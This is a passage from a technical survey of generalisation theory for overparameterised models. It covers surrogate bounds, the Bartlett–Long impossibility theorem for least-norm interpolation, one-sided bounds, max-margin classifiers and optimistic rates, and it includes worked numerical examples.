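The decomposition holds for every surrogate, including useless ones. Negrea and colleagues warn about both extremes of the conditioning recipe. If the surrogate retains all the information in the sample, it is the learned predictor, and its gap is the quantity we wanted to bound. If it retains none, it is the same distribution over predictors for every dataset. Its class then has one member and uniform convergence holds trivially, but its expected training error equals the test risk of the learned predictor, so calculating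 that error is the original problem again.

They see the surrogate as a way to move between these extremes and find a useful point, but they give no rule for recognising one. The size of the bound is a poor guide. In the bit-string example, the bound shrinks as the surrogate discards more bits and is smallest when all 40 are gone, which is the circular case.

In regression, too, the argument is circular if the surrogate is w⋆ itself. The class then has one member and the risk difference is the entire excess risk of ŵ, so uniform convergence contributes nothing. The denoised surrogate is better because its estimate of the signal still comes from a finite sample, and uniform convergence bounds the resulting error. In the junk-features example, that error is about 0.0001 out of an excess risk of 0.0006.

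A sensible test of a surrogate is whether its training error and the risk difference are easier to find than the original predictor's test risk. The denoised surrogate's training error is easy to find because it is the average squared noise, but finding the risk difference is still most of the work in the benign overfitting proof. The bit-string surrogate does worse, because finding its training error takes about as much counting as finding the classifier's test error directly.

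### Whether a bound on the surrogate explains the original

Nagarajan and Kolter anticipated this kind of defence. In their linear example, setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with few parameters, a small test error and a good uniform bound. They object that such a bound "would not fully explain" why the original classifier generalises, and that their theorem rules out extending the bound to that classifier.

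The theorem rules out only an extension that is itself a two-sided uniform bound. The last step of the surrogate decomposition is a direct calculation, which the theorem allows. In the linear example with D = 1000n, this calculation shows that removing the noise weights changes the test error by only about 4 in 100,000, which completes the proof.

But the objection about explanation still has some force. The signal weights in that example are 2nu for every sample, so the surrogate class has one member and uniform convergence over it is trivial. The explanation comes entirely from the calculation showing that the noise weights rarely matter. Uniform convergence would contribute substantially only if the algorithm had to estimate the signal.

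Nagarajan later sketched a similar plan in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, as a dialogue between an Optimist and a Pessimist. The Optimist proposes to bound a simple part of a network by uniform convergence, then use knowledge of the distribution to extend the bound to the whole network. A crude way to extend it uses unlabelled data, because the error rates of two classifiers can differ by no more than the rate at which they disagree. If they agree on all of 10,000 fresh unlabelled inputs, a standard inequality limits their disagreement rate to about 1.2% at 95% confidence.

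The Pessimist replies that an explanation should use only the information available to the learner, since otherwise it may amount to a hold-out test. The Optimist answers that some favourable properties of a distribution cannot be inferred from the training sample. In high-dimensional regression, for example, the sample contains no information about directions outside the span of its inputs without assumptions about the distribution. In such cases the learner was lucky, and an explanation may describe how. The denoised surrogate fits the Optimist's view because it depends on the true weights and the input covariance, neither of which the learner knows. It can explain why ŵ predicts well on Gaussian data but cannot be used to certify a model from its training data.

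Koehler and colleagues raise a different objection. They credit the surrogate argument with revealing a connection between noiseless learning and interpolation, but point out that it neither shows that low norm is the key to good generalisation nor predicts the worst error of other low-norm interpolators. The objection is right for the regression result, because its calculation of the noise term uses the exact formula for ŵ. That result gives no guarantee for an interpolator whose norm is slightly above the minimum, whereas uniform convergence of interpolators does. However, the surrogate method does not need a norm, so it can handle the bit-string classifier.

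### Surrogates for the two spheres and for gradient descent

The two-spheres network is a harder test because nobody has an exact formula for what training produces at finite width. Bachmann and colleagues say that, unlike Negrea and colleagues, they analyse the network itself, in the limit of infinite width, so any flaw they find is in the model rather than in an approximation. Their remedy, a larger output bias, changes how the network is trained.

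Their theory also suggests why the failure disappears beyond a critical sample size. The quantity β²γ determines whether the network gets the projected training points right. For equally large classes, they approximate it by replacing the kernel matrix with its average. As n grows, the approximation tends to the sum of the radii divided by their difference. For radii 1 and 1.1 this limit is 21, well above the 11 at which the network gets every projected point right. A large enough sample should therefore remove the failure for any non-zero output bias.

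The remedy falls short of defending uniform convergence because it fixes the problem for only one bad dataset, and a uniform bound would have to cover every other typical dataset too. It also does not explain why the network with a small bias predicts well.

The selections of eigenfunctions that Bachmann and colleagues tried for that network are in effect surrogates. The single eigenfunction that contributed most to the predictions classified all training and test points correctly, but in small samples it still failed on the projected points. A good surrogate must therefore both predict accurately and lose the dependence on individual training points that creates the bad dataset.

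Researchers also use surrogates to study gradient descent on convex losses. They add Gaussian noise to the final weights and analyse the noisy algorithm, because the noise limits how much information the weights carry about the sample. In *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (2022), Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, including Dziugaite and Roy from the surrogate paper, proved that none of the existing information-theoretic frameworks they considered can establish the best achievable worst-case rates for gradient descent. According to *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (2023), these limitations remain when the algorithm is perturbed with noise.

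## The argument that the learned model alone does not carry enough information

Bartlett and Long (2021), in *Failures of Model-dependent Generalization Bounds for Least-norm Interpolation*, proved that any bound on the excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator must sometimes be far too large if it uses only the learned predictor, the sample size and the confidence level. This includes bounds that use the learned predictor only through the norm of its weights. The proofs of benign overfitting rely on the input covariance or the true weights, which a learner does not know.

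### Bounds computed from the learned predictor

Bartlett and Long consider functions ε(h, n, δ) of a predictor h, a sample size n and a failure probability δ. Such a function is a valid bound if, for every n and every distribution in a broad family, the minimum-norm interpolator ŵ satisfies

L(ŵ) − Bayes risk ≤ ε(ŵ, n, δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The family contains every joint distribution of inputs and labels whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance 1. How someone proved the bound does not matter. It may come from uniform convergence over a norm ball whose radius depends on ŵ, or from some other argument.

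The theorem also assumes that, for a fixed predictor, doubling the sample size raises the bound by at most a constant factor. Bounds that fall as the sample grows meet this condition automatically, so it excludes only bounds that get much worse with more data.

For every such bound there are distributions with Gaussian inputs, one for each sample size n, on which overfitting is benign and the excess risk of ŵ falls as 1/√n. Yet for most n the bound exceeds a fixed positive constant with probability at least 1/2. Here "most" refers to blocks of sample sizes that run from one square number to the next. Beyond a certain sample size, the share of exceptions in each block is at most a constant divided by log(1/δ). For large n the proof gives a smaller share, of order δ + 1/n.

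### Two distributions that produce the same weights

The proof compares a continuous case, in which overfitting is benign, with a finite case, in which it is harmful. In the continuous case, the inputs are Gaussian in about n² dimensions. One direction has variance 1/81, and the others have equal variances that add up to about 1/n². The true weight vector has length 1, and the noise variance σ² is 1/81 before an adjustment described below. With one strong direction and about n² weak ones, the noise part of the benign overfitting theorem is of order 1/n, while the error in the signal part gives the slower rate of 1/√n.

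The finite case uses 2n fixed inputs drawn from the same Gaussian. Every training and test input is one of these points, picked at random, and each draw comes with fresh label noise. An interpolator that has memorised the noise at a point will often have to predict there again.

Some inputs appear several times in the training sample with different labels, and no predictor can fit all of those labels. Bartlett and Long therefore define the algorithm to choose the shortest weight vector among those that minimise the training error. At a repeated input, it predicts the average of the labels. The learned weights thus depend only on the distinct inputs and their averaged labels.

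The next step makes this list look like an ordinary Gaussian sample. With a fixed number of draws, drawing one point often would leave fewer draws for the others. Bartlett and Long avoid this dependence by making the number of draws random, with a Poisson distribution of mean 2n ln 2, or about 1.39n. The counts at different points are then independent, and each point appears in the sample with probability 1/2. With n = 10,000, there are 20,000 points, of which on average 10,000 never appear, 6,931 appear once and 3,069 appear more than once.

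The distinct inputs are therefore about n independent Gaussian draws. Their labels are ordinary except that some are averages. Bartlett and Long build the same averaging into the labels of the continuous case, which lowers its noise variance to about 0.83σ². If the sample size in the continuous case is also drawn from the distribution of the number of distinct points, the learned weights have exactly the same distribution in both cases.

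The two cases have different risks. In the finite case, the old and new noise give an expected squared error of 2σ² at a point that appeared once, and (1 + 1/k)σ² at a point that appeared k times. Averaging over all 2n points, including those that never appeared, gives an excess risk of about 0.42σ², however large n is. A valid bound must be at least this large in that case, except with probability δ. Because the weights have the same distribution in the continuous case, the bound must usually be large there too, even though the true excess risk tends to zero.

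The sample size that enters the bound is about 1.39n in the finite case and n in the continuous case. These differ by less than a factor of 2, so the mild condition limits the effect on the bound to a constant factor. The continuous sample size is random, with a standard deviation of about 71 when n = 10,000. Every size near n has a probability of at least a constant over √n, so the bound can be small at only a few of them. The theorem is therefore stated for most n rather than all n. Bartlett and Long leave open whether the distribution has to change with n.

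### Training error and the generalisation gap

Koehler and colleagues reply that the theorem does not contradict their Gaussian-width bound. The theorem rules out only bounds that cannot use the training error or the noise level. Uniform convergence of interpolators uses the fact that the training error is zero, and it bounds the generalisation gap rather than the excess risk.

The construction provides a check on this reply. The training error is about 0.28σ² in the finite case, because repeated inputs have conflicting labels, and zero in the continuous case. The training error therefore distinguishes the two cases, and a bound for interpolators does not apply to the finite one.

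But a small change to the construction removes this difference. Suppose each of the 2n points has a single noisy label that never changes. Repeated inputs now have the same label, the training error is zero, and the distinct examples are independent draws from the original Gaussian model. The interpolator makes no error on the half of the points that it has seen and has an average squared error of about σ² on the rest, so its test risk is about σ²/2. Predicting each point's fixed label would give no error, so the Bayes risk is zero and the excess risk is also about σ²/2. In the Gaussian model, the same weights have an excess risk close to zero. Knowing that the training error is zero is therefore not enough for a tight bound on excess risk.

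The table gives the limits for large n, in units of σ².

| Case | Training error | Test risk | Bayes risk | Excess risk | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite set, fresh noise at each draw | 0.28 | 1.42 | 1 | 0.42 | 1.14 |
| Gaussian inputs, same weights as above | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Finite set, one fixed label per point | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gaussian inputs, same weights as above | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

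Bounding the gap handles the version with fixed labels, because the gap there is smaller than in the matching Gaussian model and a bound that tends to σ² is valid for both. Bounding the gap while ignoring the training error would fail on the original construction, where the gap is 1.14σ² in the finite case and 0.83σ² in the continuous one. A bound that covered both cases and did not rise with n would be at least 36% too large in the continuous case, so it could not prove consistency. The reply therefore needs both to bound the gap and to account for the training error, and doing both answers either version of the construction.

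### Information about the inputs

The Gaussian-width bound is also outside the class for a simpler reason. Bartlett and Long require a bound to hold for every distribution with light tails, including those on finite sets, but Koehler and colleagues assume Gaussian inputs, so their theorem need not hold on finite sets. The bound's formula also contains the input covariance, which is not part of the learned predictor.

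Even among Gaussian distributions, the weights and the sample size do not determine the test risk. In the junk-features model with n = 10,000, total junk variance λ = 100 and noise variance σ² = 1, the junk weights have a squared length of about 100 and the test risk is about 1. Doubling both λ and σ² leaves the squared length at about 100 but raises the test risk to about 2. The leading term of the Gaussian-width bound, ‖ŵ‖²λ/n, matches the test risk in both cases because it includes the variance of the inputs.

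The total variance of the inputs is easy to estimate from a sample, but using it can make the bound too loose. In the continuous case of the Bartlett–Long construction with n = 10,000, ‖ŵ‖² is about 10 billion because the weak directions have so little variance. The bound's leading term is about 12,700 if it uses the total variance of all directions, but about 0.0103, which matches the test risk, if it uses only the variance of the weak ones. Always predicting zero would have a risk of at most 0.023, so the bound shows that overfitting is benign here only if one can separate the strong direction from the weak ones.

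Bartlett and Long conclude that a proof of benign overfitting needs additional information, "such as properties of the covariance". They also point out that the sample covariance is a poor substitute. In this example, the true covariance has about 100 million eigenvalues of 10⁻¹⁶. In their place, the sample covariance has almost 10,000 eigenvalues of about 10⁻¹², and the rest are zero. The sample does reveal the strong direction and the total variance of the weak ones. Someone who assumed Gaussian inputs could therefore estimate the leading term from the sample, but the learned weights can't justify that assumption.

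### Bounds that use the whole training sample

In the finite case, the repeated inputs are visible in the training sample, so the Bartlett–Long construction does not rule out bounds that use the whole sample. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove a limit for such bounds too. They study classification without label noise and call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the test risk for every algorithm and every distribution.

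The first result concerns bounds that use the sample and the learned predictor but assume nothing about the algorithm or the distribution. The VC dimension of a class is the size d of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. In the example, the true labelling of such a set is chosen at random, and n training inputs are drawn from the set. One algorithm happens to be biased towards the true labelling and returns it, so its test error is zero. Another returns a random labelling that fits the sample, so it is wrong on about half of the inputs it has not seen.

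Given the sample, every labelling that fits it is equally likely to be the true one. The sample and the learned predictor therefore have the same joint distribution under both algorithms, and no formula can determine from them which algorithm was used. If n is at most d/2, at least half of the inputs are unseen, and the second algorithm's test error is about 1/4 or more. Any estimate must therefore be off by about 1/8 for at least one of the algorithms. Gastpar and colleagues show that this happens for roughly half of the combinations of algorithm and distribution, unless the estimate already fails for the algorithms that favour the true labelling.

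Margin bounds illustrate the consequence. Suppose that the inputs are uniform on a sphere, a plane through the centre separates the classes, and the algorithm favours exactly this plane. The plane has zero test error, but some training points lie very close to it, so a bound that is small only for large margins is large. The bound must be large because another algorithm could have produced the same plane and the same margins on a problem where the plane misclassifies points outside the training set.

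Knowing the algorithm can help. For example, if an algorithm ignores the data and always returns the same predictor, that predictor's training error is an excellent estimate of its test risk. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that an algorithm that learns one suitable group of problems well cannot have a tight bound across a larger group. In their example, an input is a list of d numbers from 0 to 10, and the label is a weighted sum of them modulo 11. Any two different rules of this kind disagree on 10/11 of all inputs, so the learned rule is either perfect or wrong about 91% of the time.

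Suppose the algorithm prefers an n-dimensional family of rules and has n examples, with n less than d. Some rule in the family usually fits the sample even if the true rule is outside the family, so the algorithm returns the same answer whether or not the true rule is in the family. Even with a full description of the algorithm, no estimate can come within 0.45 of the test error with probability above 0.6 on all these problems, and a coin toss between the two possible error rates already succeeds with probability 0.5.

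Gastpar and colleagues describe the earlier impossibility theorems as limited to uniform convergence and a linear classifier. This understates Bartlett and Long's work, which concerns regression and covers every way of deriving a model-dependent bound. The 2023 results of Gastpar and colleagues cover many algorithms and architectures and use the same distribution at every sample size. However, these results require a bound to be tight over very different labellings, so they do not rule out a tight bound for one algorithm on Gaussian data with a linear signal. The Gaussian-width theorem provides such a bound.

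Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* that an algorithm has a tight bound on a given collection of distributions if it is stable enough, meaning that its loss changes little when several training examples are removed. They also relate tight bounds to the conditional variance of the algorithm's loss. Intuitively, if the test risk can still vary widely once the sample is known, no estimate based on the sample can be accurate.

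The same work makes the negative result depend more explicitly on the algorithm's preferences. For a class of large VC dimension d and at most √d/10 examples, there is a set of predictors and a collection of noiseless problems such that, if an algorithm always returns a member of the set when one fits, any estimate of its test error is off by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6. Gastpar and colleagues leave open what happens for sample sizes between √d and d.

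### Explaining success and certifying a model

Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for overparameterised models should state either the distributions for which it is tight or the assumptions it makes about the algorithm. They accept that some people may not care about uniform tightness, since they can check whether a bound is tight for a particular trained model. The Gaussian-width theorem fits the first option. Its assumptions are explicit, and under them it predicts which covariances allow benign overfitting and how the worst risk rises with the norm.

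An explanation, such as the benign overfitting theorem, may take the distribution as known and derive the predictor's success from it. A certificate has to convince someone who has the trained model and some data but does not know the distribution. The Bartlett–Long theorem limits certificates but not explanations, and its proof uses the benign overfitting theorem to show that the excess risk vanishes.

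A held-out test set is the simplest certificate. In the original construction, 1,000 fresh examples would separate the two cases that cannot be told apart from the weights. The average squared error would be about 0.0175 in the finite case and 0.0103 in the continuous one, each with a sampling error of about 5%. But the test set would not show why the errors differ. Gastpar and colleagues make this objection to validation sets in general, and to some numerically tight bounds that do not identify which properties of the algorithm and distribution made learning succeed.

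Researchers have often wanted the same formula to give a tight guarantee and explain generalisation. Zhang and Louis say that generalisation measures have had these two aims from the start, and that tight bounds have mostly proved elusive. A method that fails at one aim can still achieve the other. A bound with a large constant can still identify the right quantity, as the norm-ball bound does in the junk-features model, and a test set can certify a network even if nobody can explain why it generalises.

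Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, explain the need for assumptions with a counting argument. Suppose an unknown function maps the numbers 0 to 18 to the same range, and we know three of its values. Then 19¹⁶ functions fit, and at any other point they are divided equally among the 19 possible values, so the data alone give no reason to prefer any prediction. Experience with earlier problems does not help without a further assumption, because the same argument applies to generalising from old problems to a new one.

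Sutherland, who also co-wrote the Gaussian-width paper, and two co-authors distinguish guarantees on test risk from guarantees on the generalisation gap. Uniform convergence bounds the gap for small classes, but the training error may still be high. An interpolator has zero training error, so its gap equals its test risk, and a tight bound on either needs the same outside assumptions. They consider it still unclear, "after much investigation", whether explanations based on uniform convergence apply to practical neural networks.

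## Whether one-sided bounds escape the objections

The impossibility proofs for two-sided bounds all use a good predictor that does badly on some typical dataset. Bartlett and Long object that a guarantee of good performance only has to show that bad predictors are unlikely to fit the training data well, so it need not exclude such cases. On their reading, Nagarajan and Kolter's example shows that uniform convergence can underestimate a predictor's accuracy, which would matter to someone trying to prove that an algorithm predicts poorly. Bartlett and Long make the same point about the regression version by Negrea and colleagues, so neither argument rules out a one-sided bound.

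### Whether existing proofs are one-sided

Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their theorem does not apply to one-sided bounds, but they reply that existing techniques bound both sides and are not easy to make purely one-sided. A bound based on Rademacher complexity, for example, limits the absolute gap, so it cannot be smaller than ε_alg.

PAC-Bayesian bounds look like an exception. They concern a random predictor, drawn from a distribution that may depend on the data, and textbooks usually state them one-sidedly. But they come from a limit on the quantity

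a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)),

where a is the average training error and b the average test error. This quantity is large whenever a and b are far apart, whichever is larger. With a test error of 0.01 and a training error of 1, it is ln 100, or about 4.6. Nagarajan and Kolter examined the two main ways of turning such bounds into bounds for a single trained network. In their linear example, one kind of bound can never fall much below 0.22, and the other stays close to 1. They suspect that no other conversion is strictly one-sided, but do not prove it.

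This answer describes common practice in 2019, but the older counting argument for perfect fits was already an exception. That argument is one-sided because it uses only the chance that a bad classifier labels the whole sample correctly. The later proof by Koehler and colleagues is also one-sided. But dropping one side of the bound is not enough by itself, because the one-sided gap is also large for the norm ball in the junk-features model.

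### A one-sided bound that follows from consistency

Zhou and colleagues point out that a one-sided bound always exists once we know that an algorithm is consistent. We keep only the datasets on which the learned predictor has test risk at most σ² + ε, where ε shrinks to zero slowly enough that these datasets always have total probability at least 1 − δ. The class consists of the predictors that the algorithm returns on these datasets. Training error is never negative, so test risk exceeds training error by at most σ² + ε for every predictor in the class, and this bound tends to σ².

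In the junk-features example with n = 10,000, the expected excess risk is about 0.0006. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds 0.012 on at most 5% of samples. The class of outputs from the remaining samples therefore has a one-sided bound of 1.012 at 95% confidence, far tighter than any bound the Gaussian-width theorem gives at that sample size.

The bound is correct but explains nothing, because choosing the class required knowing the test risk. Zhou and colleagues say the difference between deriving consistency from uniform convergence and deriving uniform convergence from consistency is "essentially one of viewpoint", but the direction matters for an explanation. A bound explains something if its class is defined without reference to test risk, for instance by a norm and zero training error, and the risk is then derived from that definition. Such a bound also covers predictors whose risk nobody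 has calculated, such as interpolators with 1.1 times the minimum norm, about which the class of good outputs gives no information.

Requiring the same class to work for several distributions also excludes the trivial bound, and the designer of a bound rarely knows the true distribution anyway. Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022) adopt this requirement in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* and prove that even one-sided bounds can then fail.

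### Signal and memorisation in a maximum-margin classifier

Their linear problem is essentially that of Nagarajan and Kolter in different units. An input with label y is x = yμ + ξ, where μ is an unknown direction of length 1 and ξ is a random junk vector of fixed length in the other d − 1 directions. There is no label noise. If each junk coordinate has variance s², the squared length of ξ is about ds². The result depends mainly on the signal-to-noise ratio

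κ = n/(ds²).

After rescaling, Nagarajan and Kolter's example has κ = 1/8 for every n. With 1,000 times as many junk coordinates as examples, s² is 0.008.

The margin of a classifier w of length 1 is its smallest score y⟨w, x⟩ on the training examples. Gradient descent on the logistic loss moves a linear classifier towards the largest possible margin. When d is much larger than n, this maximum-margin classifier coincides with the minimum-norm interpolator of the labels, which has an explicit formula. Glasgow and colleagues require only that d be a sufficiently large multiple of n, and the formula does not apply in that setting.

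The classifier w = μ has margin 1 and makes no errors. A pure memoriser sums yξ over the training examples, where y is the label and ξ the junk vector, and scales the result to length 1. The junk vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so the memoriser has margin about 1/√κ on every training example. When κ is below 1, this margin is larger than that of μ, although the memoriser does no better than chance on new inputs.

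The maximum-margin classifier combines the two. If their weights are in the ratio 1 to 1/√κ, the margin is √(1 + 1/κ), larger than either classifier achieves alone. If we ignore the small inner products between different junk vectors, the classifiers compare as follows for κ = 1/8 and s² = 0.008.

| Classifier | Score from signal | Score from own junk | Margin | Share of maximum | Error on new inputs |
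|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 33% | 0 |
| Memoriser only | 0 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 94% | 50% |
| Maximum margin | 0.33 | 2.67 | 3 | 100% | about 0.004% |
| Maximum margin, signal reversed | −0.33 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 78% | about 99.996% |

The maximum-margin classifier gets eight times as much of its training score from junk as from signal, the same as the 32 to 4 ratio in Nagarajan and Kolter's example. On a new input, the memorised junk adds only a random term with a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the small signal part determines the prediction.

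### How an altered twin defeats one-sided bounds

The last row of the table shows a bad predictor that fits the training data perfectly. Glasgow and colleagues obtain it from a twin distribution, which has −μ in place of μ and is otherwise identical. Reversing the signal part of every input in a sample from the original distribution, while keeping the junk and the label, gives a typical sample from the twin. The maximum-margin classifier trained on this new sample has a reversed signal part but has memorised the same junk vectors.

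This classifier's score is 2.67 − 0.33 = 2.33 for every example in the original sample, so it makes no training errors, but it is almost always wrong on new inputs from the original distribution. Any class that contains the algorithm's typical outputs for both distributions therefore has a one-sided gap close to 1.

The proof lets the class miss the output on a quarter of samples and lets the bound fail on another quarter, which still leaves almost half of all samples. The theorem covers every κ between 0 and 1 if d/n is large enough, and every algorithm whose margin is close enough to the maximum. (The appendix writes out the linear case only for two-sided bounds, but the twin argument that it uses for margin bounds also proves the one-sided result.)

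This meets Bartlett and Long's objection directly but requires a stronger assumption. The assumption is mild in practice, because a class defined by a norm is symmetric between μ and −μ and so contains the outputs for both. Glasgow and colleagues acknowledge that for a single distribution their method rules out only two-sided bounds.

The same twin does not widen the generalisation gap in the junk-features regression model. Reversing the informative inputs, while keeping the junk inputs and the labels, gives a modified sample that (−ŵ_S, ŵ_J) interpolates. The average squared error of this predictor on the original sample is about 4‖w⋆‖², and its test risk is about σ² + 4‖w⋆‖². The gap is σ², the same as for ŵ. With squared loss, reversing the signal raises the training error as well as the test risk, whereas a classifier's training error depends only on the signs of its scores.

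### Why a large margin is not enough

Classical margin bounds take account of more than the sign, so they might seem to avoid the problem. They typically have the form

L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + G/margin^p,

with p equal to 1 or 2 and the same G for every classifier. The twin's classifier has a margin of 7/3 on the original sample and a test error of almost 1, so G must be at least about (7/3)^p. For the properly trained classifier, which has a margin of 3, the bound is then at least (7/9)^p. That is 0.78 for p = 1 and 0.60 for p = 2, although the true error is about 4 in 100,000.

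For general κ below 1, this lower limit is ((1 − κ)/(1 + κ))^p. It does not depend on s, so the guarantee stays above a constant even if the junk variance shrinks and the true error tends to zero. The limit is weaker for steeper bounds, and with p = 10 it is only 0.08 in the example. The bound is poor here even though the margin is as large as possible, whereas in the half-space example of Gastpar and colleagues a margin bound was large because the margin was close to zero.

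No bound that uses only the margin could separate the classifiers in the table. The signal-only classifier has a third of the maximum margin and classifies new data perfectly, while the memoriser has 94% of the maximum margin and does no better than chance. A classifier with half the maximum margin can have a signal part of −0.65, which has the wrong sign and is about twice as large in magnitude as the maximum-margin classifier's.

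### What a near-maximum margin guarantees

The guarantee that Glasgow and colleagues prove uses how close the margin is to the best possible one. Because the junk vectors are nearly perpendicular, giving all n of them a score of at least c takes a junk part of squared length at least about κc². A classifier of length 1 with signal part a therefore has a margin of at most about

a + √((1 − a²)/κ).

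Without any signal, the margin is at most 1/√κ, so a classifier with a larger margin must have learned some signal. In the example, this threshold is 94.3% of the maximum margin. A classifier with 99% of the maximum margin has a signal part of at least 0.20 and a test error of at most about 1%. For small κ, the guarantee disappears once the margin falls short of the maximum by a fraction of only about κ/2.

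The full theorem bounds the test error of every near-maximum-margin classifier by 2 exp(−κ/(36s²)) + exp(−n/8). (The published statement omits the factor 2 that appears in the proof.) This bound is looser than the calculation above. With d = 1000n and κ = 1/8, it exceeds 1, and it falls to 1% only when d is about 12,000n.

Glasgow and colleagues describe their result as not based on uniform convergence, which is correct under their definition because they require the class to be fixed before the sample is drawn. But their theorem holds simultaneously for all near-maximum-margin classifiers of the sample, much as uniform convergence of interpolators holds for all low-norm predictors that fit the sample exactly. Maximising the margin at a fixed norm is equivalent to minimising the norm at a fixed margin, so a classifier with 99% of the maximum margin has about 1.01 times the minimum norm. In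 both cases the class depends on the sample and excludes the predictors used in the impossibility proofs.

Knowing the algorithm can remove the need for a near-maximum margin. Gradient methods that start from zero produce weighted sums of the training inputs, and such a sum cannot include an example's junk without also including its signal. Glasgow and colleagues prove that a large average margin is then enough. A classifier of this kind with half the maximum-margin classifier's average margin has about half that classifier's signal part. (For κ below 1, the exponent in the published error bound is missing a factor of κ² that the steps of the proof require.) The reversed classifier's large margin in the table is misleading because that classifier is not a weighted sum of the training inputs.

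In noisy regression, ridge regression can avoid fitting the noise, but here penalising the norm favours memorisation, because the memoriser reaches a given margin with a smaller norm than the signal does. Weak weight decay still leads to the maximum-margin classifier, for which uniform convergence fails.

### The two-layer network

No linear classifier can solve the second problem of Glasgow and colleagues. The signal is one of four vectors, ±μ₁ with label +1 and ±μ₂ with label −1, where μ₁ and μ₂ are perpendicular. The model is a network with one hidden layer, fixed output weights of +1 or −1, and activation max(0, z)^h with h between 1 and 2. Setting h = 1 would give the ordinary ReLU.

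A hidden unit that supports the label +1 has to deal with two clusters whose signals point in opposite directions. It can ignore the signal and memorise the junk in both clusters. Its outputs on one example from each cluster then add up to 2(2/κ)^(h/2), if its weights have length 1. Or it can specialise in one cluster and use both signal and junk there, which gives a total of (1 + 4/κ)^(h/2). Specialising is better exactly when

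κ > 2^(1 + 2/h) − 4,

which is a simplified form of the threshold that Glasgow and colleagues state. For h = 1.5 the threshold is about 1.04.

Above the threshold, every network with a near-maximum margin has test error that vanishes exponentially as s² tends to zero, provided d/n is large enough. Below it, some near-maximum-margin network uses no signal and misclassifies exactly half of new inputs. One-sided uniform bounds fail between the threshold and κ = 4, because in that range a specialised unit gets more of its score from junk than from signal. The twin distribution here swaps μ₁ and μ₂. With the ordinary ReLU, the threshold is 4, so the range is empty.

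As far as Glasgow and colleagues know, this was the first proof, outside the regime where networks behave like linear models, that a neural network generalises where uniform convergence fails. The proof does not show that training finds such a network. Gradient descent on a network of this kind may stop at a stationary point of the margin problem that is far from the maximum.

### Later results on margins

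*Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (2023) studies such stationary points, which satisfy a set of equations called the KKT conditions. It allows noisy labels and proves a bound for every linear classifier that is a sum of the vectors yx with positive weights of similar size. For k clusters with centres of length ‖μ‖ and junk coordinates of variance 1, overfitting is benign if n‖μ‖⁴ is much larger than k²d. In the units used above, with the number of clusters fixed, the condition is that n/(ds⁴) is large. This ratio equals κ/s², which also controls the error in the noiseless linear problem.

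*Universality of max-margin classifiers* (2023) derives the exact limiting test error of the maximum-margin classifier without assuming well-separated clusters or Gaussian data. The classifier can come close to the Bayes error only if it is overparameterised. Its excess error is small if the variances of the inputs decline slowly across directions and the true signal lies mostly in the high-variance directions, much as in the benign overfitting theorem for regression. The paper analyses this one classifier directly, so its result gives no guarantee for others with nearly the same margin.

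Margin bounds based on uniform convergence can still work on other problems. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) uses Rademacher complexity to prove a width-independent bound on the test error of every two-layer sine network that fits the training data with a normalised margin above a constant. The task is to add numbers and return the remainder after division by a fixed number, so every part of the input affects the label, with no separate junk coordinates to memorise.

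## How far the successes reach beyond Gaussian linear regression

The Gaussian-width theorem covers linear predictors with zero training error and squared loss, on Gaussian inputs whose labels follow a linear rule. Later work relaxed most of these assumptions. The assumption of Gaussian inputs has been the hardest to relax, because the minimax comparison in the proof needs it.

### Predictors that nearly fit the data

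Training seldom reaches exactly zero error. Early stopping, an explicit penalty or rounding in the computer can each leave some. Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Rates*, therefore bounded the test risk of every predictor in a class, whatever its training error. Up to corrections that vanish as n grows, their bound is

L(w) ≤ (√L̂(w) + W/√n)².

Here W is the Gaussian width of the class in the weak directions. For a linear class on Gaussian inputs, the width divided by √n is exactly the Rademacher complexity. An "optimistic" rate improves as the training error falls. At zero training error, the formula reduces to the earlier W²/n. The bound of Srebro and colleagues had the same form, but with large constants and logarithms where this one has a factor of 1.

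The formula also holds for the predictors that made the worst gap over the norm ball diverge. In the junk-features example, one of them had a training error of about 40 and a test risk of about 50. Its complexity term is about 1, so the formula bounds its test risk by (√40 + 1)², or about 54.

A stronger version adapts to each predictor's norm by replacing W/√n with ‖w‖√(Tr(Σ₂)/n). It therefore applies to ridge regression at every penalty strength. Suppose we minimise ‖Y − Xw‖² + t‖w‖² in the junk-features model. The junk inputs already act as a penalty of λ on the informative weights, and the explicit penalty raises this to λ + t. The junk weights fit only a fraction λ/(λ + t) of each residual. The square root of the training error is then about σt/(λ + t), and the norm term is about σλ/(λ + t). These add up to σ for every t, so the bound stays near σ² even though the training error and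 the norm vary greatly.

The table gives values for n = 10,000, λ = 100, five informative inputs and σ² = ‖w⋆‖ = 1.

| Penalty t | Norm of the weights | Training error | Test risk | Leading term of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.05 | 0 | 1.0006 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 0.25 | 1.0009 | 1.02 |
| 900 | 1.35 | 0.82 | 1.009 | 1.08 |
| 9,900 | 0.51 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.34 |

The test risk rises noticeably only in the last row, where the norm is below ‖w⋆‖ and the predictor can no longer fit the whole signal. Zhou and colleagues proved more generally that, under the benign overfitting conditions, the test risk of the best-fitting predictor of norm at most R tends to σ² uniformly over all R ≥ ‖w⋆‖. This is because w⋆ has a training error of about σ² and almost no complexity, while the interpolator has no training error and a complexity of about σ. For predictors on the line between them, the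 square root of the training error plus the complexity never exceeds about σ.

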